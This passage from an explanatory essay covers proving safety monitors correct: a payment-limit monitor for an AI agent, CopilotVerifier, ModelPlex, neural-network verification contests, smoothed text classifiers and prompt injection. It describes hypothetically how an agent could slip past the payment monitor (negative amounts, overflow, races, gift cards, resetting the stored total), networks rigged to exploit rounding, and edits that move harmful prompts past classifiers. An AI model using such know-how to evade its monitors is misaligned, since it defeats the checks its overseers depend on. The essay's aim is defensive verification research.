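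However, s is a number in the monitor's memory, and the proof establishes the rule only if s matches the amount actually sent, which is what the company cares about. The table shows four ways the two can differ, each starting with $600 already sent and s = 600.

| What happens | Stored total s afterwards | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests −$600, which the monitor subtracts but the bank ignores, and then $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
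| Two requests for $300 arrive together, and two copies of the monitor both read s = 600 before either has updated it | $900 | $1,200 |
| The agent requests $21,474,836, and the sum, stored in cents as a 32-bit integer, wraps round | −$21,474,236.96 | $21,475,436 |
| The agent buys $5,000 of gift cards with a stored credit card | $600 | $5,600 |

The statement s ≤ 1000 is still true in every row, so checking only this invariant would reveal nothing wrong with any of these monitors. The proof needs the stronger invariant that s is between 0 and 1000 and equals the amount sent to unapproved accounts today.

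Trying to prove the stronger statement shows the developer what to fix. A negative amount could take s below 0, so the monitor should refuse any request with a < 0. To avoid the overflow, it can test whether a ≤ 1000 − s instead of whether s + a ≤ 1000. The two tests are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but when s is between 0 and 1000, the subtraction always gives a number between 0 and 1000, which fits in 32 bits. With these changes, the proof no longer has to assume that amounts are nonnegative or that the arithmetic doesn't overflow.

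Simultaneous transfers require a lock, so that the monitor finishes one request before it starts the next. The developer can prove that the lock works, but only with a model of how the copies run together. The gift cards are harder, because improving the monitor's code doesn't help if the payment never reaches the monitor. Schneider makes the same point about his rule for messages. There may be many ways to send one, some of them deep in the system, and the monitor has to cover them all.

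Schneider also requires that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. If the agent can write to the file that stores s, it can reset s to 0 at any time. A crash could also leave s too low. If the monitor releases a payment and then loses power before storing the new total, it will restart with the old one. The developer can prevent this by having the monitor store the new total first, but it will then raise an occasional false alarm because it counted a payment that later failed.

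### Monitors generated from a specification

The induction above was about a rule written in ordinary algebra, but a computer runs machine code, and a programmer or compiler may make a mistake in translating the rule. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks most of this translation for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers.

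A Copilot program describes how values change over time. In one example, a thermostat averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C and turns it off if it is above 21°C. The Copilot compiler translates this description into C, a lower-level language. The C program keeps the five readings in memory and overwrites the oldest one at each step. CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that the C program behaves exactly as described. It checks each monitor separately, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is correct in general.

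The proof is another induction. CopilotVerifier first checks that the description and the C program start with the same five values. Next it assumes that they agree at an arbitrary moment, lets both take one step with an arbitrary new reading, and checks that they still agree. It also checks that both turn the heating on or off in the same circumstances. It does these checks with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver can show that no such values exist, the formula holds for all readings.

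For the thermostat, there are five formulas about the start and 44 about the step. Only 14 of the 44 are about what the thermostat does. Ten of these state that the stored values agree, and four that the C program switches the heating correctly. The other 30 state that the program never reads or writes outside its block of memory, a kind of fault that testers easily overlook.

Scott and colleagues found several bugs in the Copilot compiler by running CopilotVerifier on Copilot's existing examples. In one case, the C version of the function for a number's sign returned 1 for zero instead of 0, as Copilot defines it. Other bugs made the C program use memory incorrectly. The Copilot team already used randomized tests, but Scott and colleagues think these would have been unlikely to catch some of the memory bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed until recently.

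In its strict mode, CopilotVerifier rejects a monitor that adds 1 to a 32-bit input, because the addition would overflow if the input were already the largest number that fits. The user can state that the input never reaches that value, and CopilotVerifier will assume it. In the other mode, it checks only that the C program goes wrong in the same cases as the Copilot description. The first version of the payment monitor would fail in strict mode but might pass in the other, because its overflow is a fault in the description too.

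(These conditions are easy to get wrong by hand. Scott and colleagues write that adding 42 to a 32-bit number is safe if the number is below 2³¹ − 32. The correct limit is 2³¹ − 42.)

CopilotVerifier sometimes cannot prove a property that is true. One test program picks an entry from a list of two, using a position that alternates between 1 and 0. The position is always valid, but CopilotVerifier starts the induction step from an arbitrary state, in which the position might be 7. It therefore reports a possible error until the user adds the invariant that the position is below 2. As with the payment monitor, the induction needs a stronger statement than the one the developer wanted to prove. CopilotVerifier assumes the added invariant without proving it, so a false invariant could let a faulty monitor pass.

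A team at NASA's Langley Research Center flew Copilot monitors on drones to warn of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite positioning signal. The safety case for these flights used several kinds of evidence.

| Claim about the drone monitors | Evidence (Scott and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| The C code behaves as the Copilot description requires | Proof by CopilotVerifier |
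| The monitors use a bounded amount of time and memory | Randomized tests and tools that measure memory use |
| The monitors do not crash or raise exceptions | Randomized tests |

The first row is a claim of type (c), and the other two rest on clean records. Scott and colleagues do not say how many random tests the team ran, so the rule of three cannot be used to bound the failure rate. This matters because a monitor that has crashed or is still calculating when the drone changes mode misses the change, just as one with a wrong formula does.

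Another example is a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The solver took less than a second to prove that the C code raises the warning under exactly the conditions given in the Copilot description. But the description uses decimal numbers, which solvers handle poorly, so CopilotVerifier checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. The proof does not show that the rounded results are accurate, or that the monitor warns at the right distances and times. If someone entered a safe distance of 40 feet instead of 4,000, the proof would still be valid.

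### Rules about moving vehicles

A monitor can calculate the effect of approving a payment. But the effect of letting a car accelerate depends on the road and the brakes, so a proof has to include a model of how the car moves. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes ModelPlex, a method that uses such a model to produce a monitor and a proof that the monitor is correct.

Their example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle. It travels at speed v, can accelerate at A or brake at B, and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Wind, slopes and other disturbances may change its acceleration by up to d. The monitor lets the car accelerate only if the distance to the obstacle is greater than

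vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / (2(B − d)).

The first two terms give the distance the car may cover before its next decision, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop if the disturbance pushes it forward the whole time. For a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with A = 2, B = 6, d = 1 and T = 0.5, the sum is 56.6 metres. The proof again uses an invariant. If the car can stop in time now, and the monitor allows only actions after which it can still stop in time, the car never hits the obstacle.

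Fulton and Platzer insist on allowing for every disturbance up to d, including unlikely ones. A disturbance with a probability of 5% will probably occur at some point in a long drive, so a proof that ignored it would support only a claim of type (b). Allowing for every disturbance makes the monitor cautious. With no disturbance, 47 metres would be enough, so the monitor sometimes forbids acceleration that would have been safe. Simplifications made while deriving the monitor can add false alarms, but they cannot add misses.

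The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate. If ice reduces the braking from 6 to 3, the same car needs 126 metres, and a monitor that still calculates with 6 will let it accelerate at 60. ModelPlex can produce a second monitor that compares the car's observed motion with the equations. It would detect the ice when the driver braked and the car slowed too little, but by then it might be too late to stop.

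In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues applied this kind of proof to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. ACAS X tells pilots when to climb or descend. Its designers had a computer calculate the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and store it in a table, rather than writing a rule themselves.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote their own rule. For each kind of advice, they worked out the relative positions and speeds at which following it would keep the two aircraft apart, and proved this with a theorem prover that Platzer's group had built. A simplified example shows what such a rule looks like. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb at 25 feet per second. She accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until she reaches that rate. From then on, her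 total gain in height is 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since she began to climb. To be 100 feet higher when the aircraft meet, she must begin climbing at least 5.6 seconds before. If she takes five seconds to react, the advice has to come at least 10.6 seconds before.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the proved rule with the table and found situations where the table's advice was unsafe according to the rule. This helped the developers, who could examine each of those situations. Some of them may not have been dangerous, because ACAS X keeps updating its advice and may correct it in time. Jeannin and colleagues later included this possibility in their proofs.

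The theorem covers every situation that fits its assumptions, which include that the pilot follows the advice and the other aircraft keeps to its course. The proof applies to ACAS X only if every piece of advice the system can give agrees with the rule, including any advice it calculates by interpolating between table entries. Comparing the table with the rule can show this agreement only for the entries compared.

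### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the conclusion to hold but that the proof does not check. For the car, this includes the sensors. If they report that an obstacle 30 metres away is 60 metres away, the monitor will apply its formula correctly but to the wrong distance. Fulton and Platzer call the correctness of perception an open problem, because nobody knows how to state precisely when a program has recognised an obstacle.

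Scott and colleagues list the trusted base of CopilotVerifier in unusual detail. It includes Clang, which compiles the C program into the lower-level code that CopilotVerifier analyses, and the software that turns both versions of the monitor into formulas. They say they have no robust way to test the part that translates Copilot descriptions, beyond careful engineering and comparing its results by hand with those of Copilot's interpreter. The user must also make sure the code responding to an alarm does not overwrite the monitor's memory.

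The program that runs on the drone may not be exactly the one that CopilotVerifier analysed. The tool always runs Clang with optimization switched off, because optimized code is harder to match with the description. If users then switch optimization on for the drone, they rely on Clang to preserve the program's behaviour.

The trusted base can be much larger than the monitor. The thermostat is about 20 lines of C, while CopilotVerifier is 1,854 lines, not counting the libraries, the solver or Clang. The risk is smaller than this size suggests, because an error in the tools makes a monitor miss something only if the monitor also has a fault and the error hides it. The same tools also check many monitors, so their users have many chances to notice an error. Still, (c) is only as certain as the least reliable part of the trusted base, and proved systems have failed because of faults in their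 trusted bases.

Developers can shrink the trusted base by proving more of the system correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code, and the Copilot team has experimented with it as a replacement for Clang. Fulton and Platzer mention VeriPhy, which carries the proof for a vehicle monitor down to machine code. Developers still have to trust the sensors and the hardware, and that the rule matches what its author meant.

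### What proofs cost

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of labor. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its proof had taken about 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to the kernel and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. The kernel-specific work covered roughly 800 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a payment monitor of 200 lines would take about three person-months, and probably less, because a kernel is much more intricate.

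CopilotVerifier took much less work to build. Scott and colleagues finished it in just under a year by combining existing tools, and they contrast this with CompCert and a similar project, CakeML, which took several people several years. They saved effort by proving less, for example about decimal numbers. It also helped that Copilot is simple and generates C programs with no loops or recursion. Once the tool existed, users could usually verify a new monitor just by writing its description, though they occasionally had to add an invariant.

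Language models have since made the proofs themselves easier to write. In September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program and a computer-checked proof that the program met the specification. Models at the time succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which a solver fills in most of the proof. The rate was 44% in Verus, which is for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the reasoning. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the rates in late 2026 are probably higher. But most of the tasks were small, so success on them does not show that a model could prove a kernel correct.

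Writing proofs is an unusually safe job to give a language model, because a separate program checks the result. A proof that passes is valid even if the model found it by luck. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects the proof, and the model can easily try again. A company that asks a model to judge whether prompts are harmful has no such check on its answers.

The checker cannot detect that a proof proves the wrong statement. A model that fails to prove that the payment monitor keeps to its limit might assume that no request exceeds $1,000, which makes the proof easy but worthless. It might also prove only that s ≤ 1000, which is true of all four faulty monitors in the table. Somebody therefore has to read the specification and every assumption, though not necessarily the proof. For a monitor this small, most of the work is now in deciding what counts as a day or a refund and finding every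 way the agent could spend money, rather than in writing the proof.

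## Proofs for monitors that are neural networks

Once trained, the text monitor is a fixed formula that turns an input into a score. Nobody wrote its rule as a short program, but a mathematician can still prove things about the formula, even if it contains millions of numbers. She can choose a region of inputs and try to prove that the score stays above the alarm threshold everywhere in it. Such a proof establishes statement (c) for the forbidden inputs in that region, so its value depends on which inputs the region contains.

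### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a monitor receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The monitor raises an alarm when its score is above 0. The neurons h₁ and h₂ each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace a negative result with 0, an operation called a ReLU. We want to prove that the monitor raises an alarm on every one of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

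The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too weak to rule out a miss, because a score of −0.5 would be a miss.

The bound is too low because interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they cannot both be 1. The first requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second requires the opposite. We can get a tighter bound by considering two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the same bound holds. Every input falls into one of the two cases, so the monitor always raises an alarm.

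Dividing the square of possible inputs into four equal quarters would also have worked, because interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 on each quarter.

### Bound propagation

Verification tools carry bounds through a network layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. The better ones keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs, using straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

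max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, and this time we did not have to split anything.

Bounding each ReLU with straight lines is not always enough for a proof. Suppose a second network calculates h₁ twice, in separate neurons, and its score is 0.25 plus the first copy minus the second, which is always 0.25. To find a lower bound on the score, the tool needs a line below the ReLU for the first copy, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. With α = 0, the lower bound is −0.75. The best slope, α = ½, raises it to −0.25, which is still too low for a proof. A single split on whether x₁ ≥ x₂ gives the correct bound of 0.25.

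A method that uses bounds alone is sound but incomplete. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025) that such methods never miss a violation but may report one that does not exist. A complete method always reaches the right verdict, given enough time.

### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first calculates a lower bound on the score over the whole region. If this bound is above the threshold, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the tool looks for an input with a score below the threshold, which would refute the claim. If it finds none, it splits the region in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by treating the two cases of a neuron separately. It then repeats the procedure on each part, dropping any part whose bound is above the threshold.

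The running time depends mainly on how many neurons the tool has to split. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Good bounds rule out most of them many at a time, but probably no method can do this for every network.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver must set yes-or-no variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. We can build one such neuron for each clause and add up their outputs. To rule out fractional inputs, we also add x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total is then above 0 on every input if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network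 could therefore quickly determine whether a given 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this quickly for every puzzle.

Katz and colleagues proved this hardness result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Reluplex first solved a network's equations without the ReLUs, then repaired any ReLUs whose values came out wrong, and split a neuron into its two cases only if repairs kept failing. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced the huge table of advice with 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.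 The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the same questions.

### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which verifiers run on rented computers of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It adjusts the slopes of its lines to get the best bounds and then uses branch and bound. Splitting seems to matter a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, uses some of the same software to calculate bounds but never splits, and found only 544 proofs.

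A developer should not expect a 94% chance of success with her own network, because the people who proposed the questions chose networks and regions with the tools in mind. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The 18 questions about it cover changes ranging from altering one pixel to altering every pixel slightly. The contest's vision transformers, which have the same general design as language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Dolcetti and colleagues point out.

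Factors other than size can also make a network hard to verify. One set of questions in the contest comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. It disturbs "stable" neurons, which stay in one of their two cases throughout the region and so never need splitting.

The number of inputs also matters. For controllers with two to six inputs, the contest includes questions that cover every state within fixed limits, which is close to a full statement of type (c). For image classifiers, each question covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. A typical question is whether the network gives the right answer no matter how an opponent changes the pixels, as long as no value changes by more than 2/255 of its range.

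Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but doing so has drawbacks. Kaulen trained six such classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for only 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%. A wider network classified more ordinary images correctly than the first (85.4%), but the verifier reached the time limit on 14% of the images and certified only 60.3%.

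### When the verifier is wrong

A proof by one of these tools is only as reliable as the tool, which is part of the trusted base. The contest organisers penalise errors heavily, giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in 2026, though that count includes missing or unusable counterexamples.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
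|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The worst count, 955, belonged to a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such a fault is easy to notice because anyone can run the network on a supposed counterexample and check the score. A false proof is harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they learn of the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. A verifier with no recorded errors therefore has a clean record in the sense of statement (a), and proofs that a monitor is correct depend on that record.

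Two developers made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second. Nobody has proved its code correct, but the same is true of most of the programs it competed against.

The contest includes some questions designed to expose false proofs. The 3-SAT networks come from 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know every answer. SoundnessBench uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. It would be better if each tool wrote out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check, as theorem provers do. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

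Some proofs are false even when the software has no bugs, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001 and rounds it to 10⁸. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Two machines that add the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different scores.

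*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and showed that someone who can choose the network's weights can make CROWN, an ancestor of the current winner, give wrong results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently on the machine where they will run, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A neuron that calculates the sum above could trigger the alarm to switch off only on the company's servers.

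The problem can also arise in networks that weren't designed to cause it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another, so they scored the contest twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth. The looser scoring raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, which infers its "proofs" from samples and doesn't claim to be sound, but without it the number still rose from 7 to 58.

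If nobody has designed the network to exploit rounding errors, the developer can require a proof with a margin larger than those errors. The small monitor above has a score of at least 0.5, and rounding errors in such a short calculation are millions of times smaller, so its proof still holds on any ordinary machine. A margin does not protect against an opponent who designs the network to magnify the errors. For that case, the 2020 paper recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the running network, or using networks that calculate with whole numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the network as it actually runs are much harder to compute.

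### Choosing a region of text

In the image questions, the region has a clear meaning because a picture whose pixels have changed by less than 1% still shows the same thing. No similar rule works for text. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a long paragraph, and translating it into French changes every word but keeps the meaning. A developer who wants to prove something about harmful prompts must first find a region that contains them and can be described mathematically.

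One approach is to define the region by the numbers a language model assigns to a text. For VNN-COMP, Casadio and colleagues supplied two small filters, one that recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical queries. An existing model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, called an embedding, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the embedding. The researchers took each sentence that the filter should recognise, generated variations with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box around all the embeddings. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box.

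A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but the developer doesn't know which sentences they correspond to. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produced the embeddings, which is far larger than the filter.

### Smoothed monitors

The other approach counts changes to the text itself. The edit distance between two prompts is the smallest number of words that someone must add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. Verifying a language model on every prompt within a given edit distance of the original is infeasible, but a developer can wrap the model in a procedure that makes the proof easy.

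The procedure is called randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues popularised it for images in 2019, adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the classifier's most common answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed a version for sequences that deletes elements at random instead, and tested it on malware detection. The CERT-ED method adapted the idea to text in 2024. For example, a smoothed monitor might make many copies of a prompt, delete each word of each copy with probability 0.9, run the classifier on what remains, and raise an alarm if the classifier flags more than half of the copies.

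Suppose the classifier would flag 99% of all such copies of a harmful prompt, and an opponent replaces r of the prompt's words. With probability 0.9ʳ, a copy contains none of the replaced words, so it is identical to the copy the same deletions would have made from the original prompt. The opponent can therefore change the share of flagged copies by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. For r = 6 this is 47 percentage points, so at least 52% of copies are still flagged and the monitor still raises an alarm. For r = 7 the guarantee no longer holds, because the share could fall to 47%. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

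The guarantee covers the smoothed monitor, not the classifier inside it. The company has to run the classifier perhaps a thousand times for each prompt, on copies that each keep only a tenth of the words. A higher deletion rate would extend the guarantee to more edits, but each copy would keep even fewer words, so the classifier would probably flag fewer copies.

The guarantee is also partly statistical. Nobody can try every possible set of deletions, so the developer estimates the 99% from a sample and has to allow for error, as in the earlier section on random tests. The monitor also takes a new sample each time it runs, so if the true share of flagged copies is 52%, a vote among 1,000 copies still fails to reach a majority about 11% of the time.

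In 2023, Kumar and colleagues described a method that uses no randomness for attacks that only add words to the end of a prompt. The monitor checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last word, without its last two words, and so on up to a limit d. It raises an alarm if the classifier flags any version. If an opponent adds at most d words to a prompt that the classifier flags, one of the versions is the original prompt, so the monitor cannot miss it. If the opponent can add words anywhere in the text, the monitor must check many more versions, such as 166,751 to cover three added words in a prompt of 100.

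All such certificates start from a prompt that the monitor already flags, and they wrongly treat everything within a few edits of it as equally harmful. The earlier question about mushrooms that could kill a husband becomes harmless when the writer adds six words, "if he picks the wrong ones". A monitor guaranteed to flag the original question with any six words added will raise a false alarm on the longer one. The guarantee also doesn't cover a request that an opponent rewrites from scratch, because the new wording is far outside the certified distance.

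### Proving a failure rate

If a monitor makes some mistakes, (c) is false, but it may be possible to prove that the mistakes are rare. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this with small transformers that had learned to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Trying them all gives the exact accuracy, while a random sample with no errors only bounds the error rate at a stated confidence. Gross and colleagues looked for a proof that takes less computation than trying every input but gives a bound that doesn't depend on a confidence level.

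Their proofs rely on knowing how the network works. Roughly, it gives most weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can bound how much each smaller number might disturb this separately, without examining every combination. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more accurate account of the mechanism led to tighter ones. The main difficulty was that small deviations from the mechanism have no pattern of their own, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up, and their total soon dominates the bound.

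Wu and colleagues used a similar method later in 2024 on networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proof took about 30% as long as trying every input and showed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

A proof of this kind for a monitor would replace statement (b) with a stronger one, because the bound on the miss rate would be certain. But the proof needs an exact definition of the operational profile and of the right answer to every input. Nobody has either for harmful prompts, though both are easy to give for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

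### A proof about the last layer

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to verify text monitors of realistic size. They argue that safety claims for monitors such as Constitutional Classifiers rest entirely on attacks people have tried. To get a proof, they leave most of the network out of the analysis.

A classifier based on a language model works in two stages. The language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, x₁ to x_d, and the last layer turns these into a score. It calculates

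z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid, which never reverses the order of two values. The monitor raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verify only this second stage.

They take the lists that the model produces for known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, so that each xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The lowest value of z in the box is

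z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b.

z is smallest when each xᵢ takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, and the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. Then z_min = 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.38. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the box contains a counterexample.

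This is interval arithmetic again, but here it is exact, because each xᵢ appears only once in the last layer and so all of them can take their worst values together. It failed on the small network because each input appeared in two neurons. The calculation takes one step per number, and the tool never has to split anything.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a public collection of hateful text. They rotated the boxes to line up with the data, which makes them fit more tightly and leaves the scores unchanged. They tried a single box around all the points and several smaller boxes, each around a cluster of similar points. They tested each classifier at two thresholds, one that balances misses against false alarms and a lower one chosen to catch all of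 100 harmful test prompts. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. Every configuration contained a counterexample.

They also described the harmful points with Gaussian distributions, which are multidimensional bell curves. The last layer turns each one into a one-dimensional bell curve, so a standard formula gives the share above the threshold. They call this share coverage, and at the balanced thresholds it was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

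| Classifier and threshold | Harmful prompts flagged, of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 | Coverage of the Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT's coverage is 100%, but at that threshold the monitor also flags more than half of all harmless prompts. This figure follows from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.

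The single boxes were bound to contain counterexamples, because each one encloses the points for all 10,000 harmful exchanges, including those the classifiers missed. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on this data, some exchanges scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, far below every threshold. That run was enough to show that the classifiers are imperfect, without any proof.

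Llama missed none of the 100 harmful test prompts and raised only three false alarms. By the rule of three, zero misses in 100 prompts is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, and the larger set did contain misses.

We could learn more from the smaller boxes, because the clustering method leaves out isolated points and may have left out the misses. If it did, though, a counterexample in one of these boxes may be a point that no text can produce. The lowest score always occurs at a corner of the box, where every number takes an extreme value. For Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so a box has about 10¹²³³ corners, and a sample of 10,000 prompts is no reason to think that any prompt lies near the worst corner. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a counterexample back into text. They argue from the known misses that the counterexamples are more than artefacts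 of the boxes' shape, but this argument applies only to boxes that contain a known miss.

If a box had passed, the proof would have covered every text that the model maps into it, including texts that nobody has written yet. But many harmful prompts would have been outside the box. The single box that Kezins and colleagues built for Llama from 9,900 exchanges contained only 23% of the 100 harmful ones they had held back. Dividing it into clusters raised this to 28% at best. Boxes can also contain many harmless exchanges. GPT-2's single box held 83% of the new harmful exchanges, but also between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless ones, depending on how one reads the paper's definition of precision. A classifier that passed the test on that box would have to raise a false alarm on every harmless exchange inside it.

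The coverage figures also don't match the test results. Llama flagged all 100 harmful test prompts, but the chance of that would be about one in five billion if its true detection rate were 80%. BERT flagged 86, while its coverage predicts 55. Either the bell curves fit the data badly, or the 100 test prompts were unlike the other 10,000. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges each classifier flags would have given a detection rate without any assumption about the shape of the data.

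The last layer divides the space of lists with a flat surface, and the monitor raises an alarm for any list on one side of it. Checking whether a box lies entirely on that side is easy for a classifier of any size. The hard part is getting every harmful prompt onto that side, which the language model does using billions of parameters that the proof leaves out. If an opponent adds a string of odd words that moves a harmful prompt out of the box and across the surface, the monitor misses it, even though the proof is still valid. Kezins and colleagues list the restriction to the last layer among their limitations and call a proof for the whole network an open problem.

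## Restrictions that make a forbidden action impossible

A monitor that looks for suspicious payments protects a company only if it detects them. The company can also limit its losses by giving its payment agent a bank account that holds only $1,000. It can then lose at most $1,000, whatever the agent requests and whatever the monitor misses. Like statement (c), this claim covers every possible sequence of requests, but establishing it doesn't require distinguishing good payments from bad ones.

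In security engineering, a capability is a permission that a program must hold before it can do something, such as the password to an account. Taking capabilities away gives a structural guarantee, one that comes from how the system is built. For example, if an agent's only access to a company's money is an account holding $1,000, it can lose at most $1,000. That guarantee still depends on conditions outside the agent. The loss can exceed $1,000 if the bank allows overdrafts or the agent finds the password to another account in an email. If an employee refills the account every morning, the limit is $365,000 a year. The company would still want the monitor, because the agent could send $900 from the account to a fraudster.

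### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. A classifier could look for these instructions, but it would have to recognise every possible wording. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, which keeps the email text away from the model that decides what to do.

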